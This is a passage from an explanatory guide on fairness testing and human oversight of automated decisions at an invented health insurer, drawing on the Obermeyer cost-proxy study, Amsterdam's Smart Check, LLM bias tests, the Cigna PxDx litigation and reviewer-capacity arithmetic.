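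Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile in the study, and the abstract gives 46.5% as the share after "remedying this disparity". The 46.5%, the study's best-known figure, comes from a simulation, though it is easy to misread as a share that one of the study's algorithms achieved. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin in each group were equally ill.

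### What a different target changed

The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models did not use race and differed only in the target they predicted. The table describes the highest-scoring 3% under each model.

| Target | Black patients among those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
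| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the prediction target from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The new group accounted for less of the spending, which matters if the programme exists partly to save money. But such programmes mostly work by preventing sudden crises, so even a cost-conscious insurer might do better to predict avoidable costs.

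The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That is strong evidence that the target caused most of the gap, because the rest of the model stayed the same. It does not show that patients became healthier, because nobody followed the patients a revised score would have added. The number of recorded conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file, so the true gap may have been larger than the researchers measured.

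The insurer can copy the experiment before it buys or trains a score. It would build a version of the score for each of two or three plausible targets, list the patients each version would select, and ask clinicians which list best fits the programme's purpose. Someone has to write down what that purpose is, but the comparison needs no new statistical technique.

### Equal referral rates and unequal chances

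Even with a better target, the insurer needs to compare groups, and three measures are common. The *referral rate* is the share of a group that the system refers. *Sensitivity* is the share of people in need whom it refers. *Precision* is the share of referred people who turn out to be in need.

Suppose the insurer has two groups of 10,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 800 | 800 |
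| In need | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| In need and referred | 600 | 640 |
| Referral rate | 8% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 80% |

Groups A and B have the same referral rate, but a patient in need has a 60% chance of a referral in group A and only a 40% chance in group B. The equal rates satisfy the 80% rule, a US hiring guideline under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe the rule in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

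The insurer cannot equalise all three measures, because they are tied together:

referral rate × precision = share in need × sensitivity

In each group, the referral rate times precision equals the share in need times sensitivity, because both products give the share of the whole group that is both in need and referred. For group A, that is 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. For group B, it is 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.064. If 10% of one group and 16% of the other are in need, and the groups have equal referral rates and equal precision, their sensitivities must differ.

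Someone therefore has to choose which measure matters most, based on what a referral does to people. A call from a nurse is a benefit, so the serious error is missing someone who needs it, and the insurer should give most weight to sensitivity. But in a fraud investigation, the serious error is picking someone who did nothing wrong.

Sensitivity is a useful measure only if need is defined well. If the insurer counted everyone with high costs as "in need", it would repeat the mistake in the hospital's algorithm and might find no gap.

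### Assessing people whom the score left out

In practice the insurer would not have the "in need" row of that table. It knows about the 1,600 people its nurses assessed, so it can calculate the referral rates and the precision. Those figures would give it little reason for concern, since group B's precision is slightly higher. Its records would not identify the people in need whom the score missed, 400 in group A and 960 in group B.

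To estimate how many people in need the score missed, the insurer can draw 400 unreferred people at random from each group and have nurses assess them as if the score had selected them. Each group has 9,200 unreferred people, of whom 400 in group A and 960 in group B are in need, so the nurses should find about 17 people in need in group A (400 × 400/9,200) and about 42 in group B (400 × 960/9,200).

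| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In need among 400 assessed | 17 | 42 |
| Estimate for all 9,200 unreferred (95% interval) | 390 (250 to 620) | 970 (720 to 1,280) |
| Estimated sensitivity (95% interval) | 61% (49% to 71%) | 40% (33% to 47%) |

The intervals for sensitivity do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 assessments per group, the insurer would expect to find about four people in one group and ten in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

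At half an hour each, 800 assessments take 400 hours of nurses' time. The insurer could save some of that time by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, provided it records each person's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It shouldn't sample only there, because a score that is badly biased against a group may place some of the group's sickest members far below the cut-off.

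The nurses should not see the score while they assess patients, because it may influence them. Patients who don't answer the telephone can also bias the estimate. If people in group B are harder to reach, and those nobody reaches are sicker, the estimate will make the score look better than it is. The roughly 59 people in the sample whom the nurses find to be in need should join the programme.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

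Amsterdam tried hard to make its welfare model fair and still ran into most of these problems. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) describes the model, Smart Check, which the city has since abandoned. Smart Check scored welfare applications and sent those above 0.56 to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which explicitly stated gender or racial background.

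The city trained Smart Check on its past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while the manual process flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. City officials admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. The model therefore learned to imitate caseworkers' judgements about people they had already picked out.

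Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
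| Wrong flags, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures showed bias against non-Dutch applicants. The second measure showed bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

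To correct the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. On the earlier applications, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

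When the city used the corrected model on live applications in 2023, the gap reversed, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city dropped the model after it also increased investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and proved barely better than the manual process at finding applications that deserved one.

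Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess wrong flags to a cut-off that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting kept the caseworkers' labels and adjusted for a gap in one set of old applications, so there was no strong reason to expect the correction to work on a different set. Women and Dutch applicants had also been more likely to face a needless investigation under the manual process, though the match may be a coincidence. The city replaced the manual process completely during the pilot, so it could not compare that process with the model on the same applications.

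Lighthouse Reports also argues that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another, which is an overstatement. The measures cannot all be equal across groups when the share of real cases differs between them, but a model that makes fewer mistakes can narrow several gaps at once.

Some details of the trial remain uncertain. Lighthouse Reports could not obtain individual records and relied on the city's totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Sources also disagree on the dates. The Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July for the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Lighthouse Reports' methodology puts the end of the project in November 2023, but *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also by Lighthouse Reports, puts it in the autumn of 2024.

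### Tests that change a single detail

Kusner and Loftus describe a different kind of test, which works on one case at a time. The tester creates two patient profiles that are identical except for the name, one common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other among Americans of African descent. If the treatment recommendations match, the name is not a source of bias, and the tester tests another detail.

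This kind of test suits language models, which process everything in a letter. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran one on nine models. They presented 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, in 32 versions each. The clinical facts stayed the same across versions. One version gave no social details, and each of the others added some, such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation.

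Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. The bias therefore included both withholding care and recommending unnecessary care, such as needless psychiatric referrals, which can also harm patients.

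The exact rates apply only to those models and will differ in newer ones, and explicit labels are cruder than the hints in a real letter. The insurer would have to repeat the test on its own letters with the model version it uses, running each letter several times because drafts vary. A clinician should first mark the medically relevant details, because changing a patient's age from 30 to 80, for example, ought to change some recommendations.

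Paired tests can also give false reassurance. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so it would have passed a test that changed only the patient's race. The bias came from years of unequal treatment reflected in the claims data, which editing a single field cannot reproduce. Kusner and Loftus similarly warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of it are as easy to vary as a name.

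### Monitoring, other routes and changes to the cut-off

For regular monitoring, the insurer would calculate referral rate, precision and estimated sensitivity for each group and publish an interval with each figure. If the score leads to 10 referrals in a group of 200, the referral rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 9%, so the group's underlying rate may or may not be lower than the 8% elsewhere. With 100 referrals out of 2,000, the interval narrows to 4% to 6%. For small groups, the insurer can combine several rounds of scoring or read the individual cases.

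Patients also need a way into the programme that does not depend on the score. Doctors, nurses and patients could ask for an assessment, which would be done by the same nurses and on the same criteria as for anyone else. This helps most with needs that don't appear in the claims data. But people with a regular doctor and time to telephone will use it more, so the insurer has to monitor this route by group as well. The hospital asked doctors to look at high-scoring patients, but this corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias.

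When a gap appears, the quickest response is to move the cut-off. In the example with groups A and B, the insurer could keep the total at 1,600 referrals but refer 640 people from group A and 960 from group B. If precision stayed at 75% and 80%, sensitivity would be 48% in both groups. About 120 people in need in group A would lose their referral, and 128 in group B would gain one. Precision would probably change, because a lower cut-off for group B adds less certain cases.

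Separate cut-offs also treat patients with identical scores differently because of their group, which may itself be unlawful discrimination. Lowering the cut-off for everybody avoids that but requires more nurses. A better target avoids both problems, so the insurer should try it before adjusting cut-offs. It should also decide in advance who may move a cut-off and how large a gap justifies doing so. Otherwise staff may move cut-offs in response to chance variation from quarter to quarter.

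### The dispute over protected data

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each, but many organisations would prefer not to hold that data. The researchers could detect the hospital's gap only because it had recorded patients' self-reported race. Leaving race out of a model does not make it fair, as the hospital's algorithm and Smart Check both show, though some organisations believe it does.

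The objections to collecting data on ethnic origin are serious too. The data can leak, or an employer or government can misuse it. Patients may reasonably doubt an insurer's promise to use their answers only for checking for bias, and those who decline to answer may differ from those who agree. Some US lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses without asking, but this misclassifies some people and can obscure a real gap between groups.

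In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation unless a listed exception applies. Article 9 does not cover age, sex or nationality, although the regulation's general rules do. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process the Article 9 categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not suffice, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The Commission's 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal would have extended this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class. A deployer should rely only on the amended text now in force.

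Amsterdam allowed outside scrutiny without handing over individual records, which data protection law barred it from doing. Journalists sent the city their code, and city staff ran the tests and returned only totals.

US law varies by sector. Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include some mortgage monitoring and tests that a lender runs on its own compliance. A lender may therefore have a duty not to discriminate by race but lack the data on applicants' race that it needs to check its decisions.

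The federal government has also retreated from disparate impact, the idea that unequal results can be unlawful without intent to discriminate. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. State laws and private lawsuits do not depend on federal enforcement priorities, so a deployer that stopped measuring unequal results because of the order would be taking a risk. An American health insurer would need advice on state insurance law before asking members about their race.

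### Components that pass separately and fail together

So far the insurer has had one score to check, but a referral often passes through several steps, and small gaps at each step can compound into a large one. Suppose that group B gets through at 90% of group A's rate at each of three steps: the score, the telephone call and the nurse's assessment. Each step satisfies the 80% rule, but over all three, group B gets through at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of group A's rate, which fails the rule.

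Three researchers at the Santander AI Lab argue that this is a general weakness in how banks check AI. In their example, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, consider two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has thin credit files, so estimates for its members are less certain. Each component of the lending system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

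cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Here λ measures how cautious the component is. Suppose λ is 0.3, the pass mark is 0.55, and two loan applicants each have an estimate of 0.70. The first applicant's uncertainty is 0.30, which gives a cautious score of 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.61, so that applicant gets the loan. The second applicant's uncertainty is 0.65, which lowers the score to 0.505, so that applicant does not. The check tests whether each component treats applicants with the same cautious score alike. Each component always does, so they all pass even though the approval rates diverge.

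The researchers also simulated 200 such components that all became more cautious in response to the same signal about losses. The gap in approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41 without any violations of the local check. When they added a monitor that tracked the overall gap and could restrict the components, the gap stayed at 0.052.

The example proves that passing a local check does not guarantee an acceptable overall result, but not that the interaction of many components causes the problem. A single component with the same penalty would also produce a gap, and comparing its approval rates by group would reveal it. The check in the example is simply weak. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues themselves describe the mechanism as mainly shared signals and unequal measurement.

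The simulation used formulas in place of language models, and its monitor could read the true gap directly, without delay or errors in recording who belonged to which group. In a second simulation, a monitor that compared the whole pattern of decisions with an expected one gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers designed the drift so that harmless decisions shifted first, and they do not claim that the method is better in general.

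The rest of the paper proposes an architecture called ARIA, which would monitor results across all components, limit what each may do, and make named people responsible for the joint outcome. The researchers describe five stages of field tests but have not yet reported any. The insurer can use the basic idea without the architecture by comparing groups both at each step and at the end of the chain, among patients who receive a nurse's help.

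## Organising human sign-off within the time reviewers have

Many of the controls described so far end with human review. One of them, the checker for invented rules, raises about 70 flags a day. At the insurer, the ten reviewers do most of this extra work.

### How sign-off becomes empty

A reviewer with 120 cases and six productive hours has three minutes for each case. That is enough time to read the draft and glance at the cited clause, but rarely enough to open the surgeon's report, look up earlier claims and decide whether a refusal is right.

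Reviewers who are short of time look for shortcuts, and accepting a finished draft is a convenient one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on this and related effects. People who see a system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it, which psychologists call anchoring. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Some users also take fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer is correct, and the insurer's drafts are fluent and all cite a clause.

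More time would not help a reviewer who cannot see the evidence. If the screen shows only the model's summary of the doctor's letter, the reviewer can check only whether the draft agrees with the summary. The model's provider may hold some of the missing information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a company building on another firm's model may lack technical details about it, which makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system.

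Reviewers can also lack the authority in practice to refuse a draft, even if their job description grants it. If approving a draft takes one click but rejecting it takes a written explanation and a team leader's agreement, a reviewer who rejects five drafts before lunch will be behind for the rest of the day.

Skill declines more slowly. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres began using it for other examinations. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study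 was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Human sign-off can become a formality even without AI. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the US health insurer Cigna. Software checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was one for which Cigna considered the treatment necessary. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. One former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 claims at a time. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

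One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared their PxDx cases.

In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of the wrong refusals. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed the test to find one. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

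Cigna (2023) called the portrayal of PxDx inaccurate. It described the system as software that matches codes, without AI or an algorithm, and said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. In a longer reply, Cigna added that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims. Medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes did not match, and doctors could resubmit a refused claim with an updated code. These points limit the harm PxDx could have done, but Cigna did not say in the longer reply how long a medical director spent on a claim.

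Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process satisfied this wording. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language and was an abuse of discretion. The court also noted that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm.

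At that stage of a lawsuit, a court must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The order also narrowed the case. Cigna presented unrebutted evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. The court dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*.

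In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, names two remaining plaintiffs. On 30 October, a group of Cigna plan members asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The allegations about the reviews remain unproven.

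The invented insurer's reviewers have three minutes, 150 times as long as 1.2 seconds, but the insurer has not measured how many errors they catch in that time.

### Professionals shown wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. Half the doctors received the model's normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors given the normal advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and those given the advice with errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

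The trial suggests that training alone is a weak defence. It had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether advice that is usually right does more good than harm.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved the estimates overall, but the researchers measured a 7% rate of automation bias, in which experts abandoned a correct first estimate after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it seemed to make it more severe.

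Both studies are small, and diagnosing a patient is a different task from checking a drafted refusal. Half of the advice given to the second group of doctors was wrong, far more than an insurer would tolerate. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so claims reviewers might do worse than these doctors.

### What the law requires of the human part

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems and, like the Act's other high-risk duties, does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that suits the risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by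 name. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks in general for this kind of omission, because the frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people realistically can do it.

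The insurer's drafting system may not be high-risk, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation can apply either way. It restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and adding a reviewer who approves everything does not avoid the restriction. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a drafted refusal that reviewers almost never change might itself count as an automated decision.

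Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, people can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which matters to health insurers. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so deployers should check the current text before relying on an exception.

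The UK has already changed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and the strictest limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

In the United States, the answer depends more on the state and the sector. Under the California law at issue in the Cigna case, only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. An insurer subject to that law cannot let software issue these refusals and have a person check a sample afterwards.

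### Green's objection and the replies to it

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm for a decision, to justify that use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

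Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes designing oversight under the AI Act on the assumption that individual overseers may fail, with institutional safeguards to compensate, such as collective decisions and time-limited mandates.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Laux and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, others look for problems across many cases, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. The researchers judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an overseer's presence alone does not make it effective.

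Layers of oversight answer part of Green's objection. A reviewer reading one patient's file could not find the gap in the care-programme score, but someone comparing groups could. However, the people in the extra layers also have limited time, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions under which oversight works. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent, which is close to Green's complaint.

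Green's demand for evidence is hard to dispute. The insurer can meet it by measuring how many wrong drafts its reviewers catch, but it first has to decide how to use the reviewers' time.

### How to spend 3,600 minutes

The ten reviewers have 3,600 minutes a day between them, enough to spend three minutes on each of the 1,200 drafts. The insurer could instead select 360 drafts for nine-minute reviews, which would take 3,240 minutes. In the 360 minutes left, the reviewers could spend nine minutes each on 40 more drafts, chosen at random from the other 840. Nobody would read the remaining 800 drafts before the letters went out.

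Suppose 60 of the 1,200 drafts are wrong, and the 360 selected drafts include 42 (70%) of them. Suppose also that reviewers catch 40% of the wrong drafts they see if they spend three minutes on each, and 80% if they spend nine.

- Full review catches 0.40 × 60 = 24 errors.
- Selective review catches 0.80 × 42 = 33.6 errors, and the random checks add about 0.7, for a total of about 34.

The catch rates and the 70% are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. Leaving out the random checks, selective review catches more errors if

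share of errors among the selected drafts > catch rate in the short review / catch rate in the long review

In this example, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.80, so the selection has to find more than half the errors. The table compares how many errors selective review catches, again without the random checks, with how many full review catches under two assumptions about what reviewers can do in three minutes.

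| Share of errors among the 360 | Selective review catches | Full review catches, at 40% | Full review catches, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| 70% | 34 | 24 | 36 |
| 90% | 43 | 24 | 36 |

The first row shows the result if the insurer selected the 360 drafts at random. Giving every draft three minutes would then work much better. If reviewers can catch 60% of errors in three minutes, even a selection that contains 70% of the errors is slightly worse than reviewing every draft for three minutes.

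The random checks catch less than one error a day, but they show what the selection misses. Over twenty working days, the 800 checks would include about 17 wrong drafts, of which reviewers would find about 14. Without these checks, the insurer could not tell whether the second or the fourth row of the table applied to it.

An insurer cannot review refusals selectively where the law requires a person to decide each one. Suppose 480 of the 1,200 drafts are refusals. At nine minutes each, they take 4,320 minutes, a full day's work for twelve reviewers before they review any approvals. Reviewing all 1,200 drafts at the same pace would take 30 reviewers. The insurer can hire more reviewers or reduce the volume, for instance by requesting missing documents before the model drafts anything. Giving each refusal less time would comply with the law only in form.

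### Choosing the cases and arranging the review

Even without such a law, the insurer should select all refusals first, because a wrong refusal deprives a patient of care. It can then add approvals that are expensive or hard to reverse, requests to which several rules apply, and any draft the checker has flagged. It should be wary of selecting drafts by the model's stated confidence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists misstated confidence among the common weaknesses of language models.

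Each reviewer would then have 40 difficult cases a day. These may be more tiring than 120 mixed ones, but reviewers would see errors more often. Under the assumptions above, about one in nine selected drafts is wrong, compared with one in twenty overall.

To reduce anchoring, the software can collect the reviewer's judgement before it shows the draft. The reviewer reads the doctor's letter and the relevant clauses, then records an outcome and the clause that supports it. If the draft's outcome differs, the reviewer chooses between the two and gives a reason. Working in this order also keeps reviewers in practice at deciding cases themselves.

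It takes longer, though. If it adds two minutes to each of 90 cases, reviewers spend 180 minutes that they could have used for 20 other reviews. The insurer might reserve it for refusals on medical grounds and a small random sample of other cases. The sample would show how often reviewers independently reach the same outcome as the model.

When the draft does appear, the evidence should be next to it. For the physiotherapy request, the evidence is the full text of PHY-4 and its exception for joint surgery, the relevant page of the surgeon's report, and the results of the rule checks. A clause number alone may make the draft look more reliable without helping reviewers check it. Rejecting a draft should take no more effort than approving one. The insurer could let reviewers reject with one click and a short reason, and have someone else write the replacement letter.

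Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their professional skills. At the insurer, each reviewer could spend half a day a week deciding requests without drafts. That would use 5% to 10% of its review capacity, depending on how many requests they complete in that time.

### Measures of review quality and how they mislead

The easiest measure is the override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change or reject. In the full-review example, reviewers catch 24 errors in 1,200 drafts, so the override rate is 2% if they never reject a good draft. If a better model made only 30 errors a day and reviewers caught 80% of them, the override rate would still be 2%, but reviewers would miss six errors a day instead of 36. A low override rate may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them, and a high one can come from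 a poor model or from a reviewer who misunderstands the policy.

Review times are equally ambiguous. A file left open over lunch appears to have had a thorough review, while an experienced reviewer may need only forty seconds for a simple approval. If managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will wait until it has passed before they click. Times are more useful for detecting impossible patterns, such as fifty refusals approved in ten seconds. Cigna's scorecard measured speed, and such a measure gives doctors a reason to spend less time on each claim.

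To measure the catch rate directly, the insurer plants drafts with known errors in the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers stop. One planted draft per reviewer per day gives 200 over twenty working days. If reviewers catch 150, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. Reviewing the planted drafts takes up to 90 minutes a day, time in which reviewers could check ten real cases.

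The same data give much less precise estimates for individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 also has a catch rate of 75%, but the interval runs from about 51% to 91%, so a ranking of the ten reviewers after one month would mostly reflect luck.

Planted cases can also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Invented errors are often easier to notice than real ones, so the insurer should take most of them from past wrong letters and add new ones whenever the model changes. It also needs to plant some correct drafts that look suspicious, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Reviewers should know the programme exists, and the software must block the letter if somebody approves a planted refusal.

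### When the queue exceeds capacity

The insurer's software can limit each reviewer to 40 full reviews a day. Without a limit, reviewers spend less time on each case in a busy week, even though nobody has decided that they should. The limit puts the excess cases in a visible queue instead. If 440 cases a day need full review and the reviewers can do 400, the queue grows to a full day's work in ten working days.

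The insurer cannot turn patients away, and the US claims-procedure rule generally gives an employer health plan 72 hours to decide an urgent request for care and 15 days to decide other requests made before treatment. Stopping intake therefore means that the drafting system sends no more cases to the review queue until the reviewers catch up, while new requests go to a fallback.

The fallback needs its own capacity, because the same ten reviewers cannot also run a manual process. The insurer might train staff from other departments in advance, or approve low-cost requests without review for the day and accept the cost. It should also write down what triggers the fallback, perhaps half a day's work in the queue, and who may declare it, because a manager who has to decide during a backlog will be tempted to ask everyone to work faster instead.

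### Approvals that lapse when the facts change

Even a careful approval can be out of date by the time it takes effect. Bhadane and colleagues include stale decisions among their failure codes and give the example of a claims agent that is allowed to approve payments below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid at the time, but a payment of $7,200 needs a senior reviewer.

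Bhadane and colleagues' solution is a controller, a program that every payment must pass through. They distinguish the *approval*, the recorded decision of a person or an authorised agent, from the *allowance*, the controller's permission to act on it. When the controller grants an allowance, it stores everything the decision depended on, including the amount, the evidence, the approver's authority, the $5,000 limit and the version of the policy.

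The new estimate changes one of these stored facts, so the allowance lapses. The controller checks the claim again, finds that it now needs a senior reviewer, and holds the payment. After the senior review, the controller checks all the requirements again, and just before payment it confirms that nothing relevant has changed. An event unrelated to the decision would leave the allowance in place. Even if the estimate went back down to $4,800, the old allowance would remain void and the controller would have to make a new decision.

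A simpler program that checked the amount against the limit just before payment would also have stopped the $7,200. The stored facts are more useful when a change breaks no limit. Suppose a reviewer at the insurer refuses a thirteenth physiotherapy session, and a second surgeon's report arrives an hour before the letter goes out. The report breaks no limit, but the reviewer decided without seeing it, so the refusal should go back to them.

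The researchers tested the controller in a scripted replay of 42 cases, 27 with failures and 15 without. They compared it with a version that checked each action only once. Later events invalidated 15 approvals. The full controller held 14 of those actions before they took effect and triggered compensation for the other, which had already gone out when the facts changed. The one-time version let all 15 through. Both versions caught the eight failures already present when the action was proposed.

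Given the final facts, 23 actions should not have gone ahead. Of these, 15 (65%) took effect under the one-time version and one (4%) under the full controller. The full controller also held one clean case unnecessarily because the amount had changed, though it stayed within the same authority limit.

The researchers wrote five extra cases in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval. A version that treated every change to the file as relevant repeated its decision 74 times and cancelled five valid allowances. The version that tracked only the listed facts did neither.

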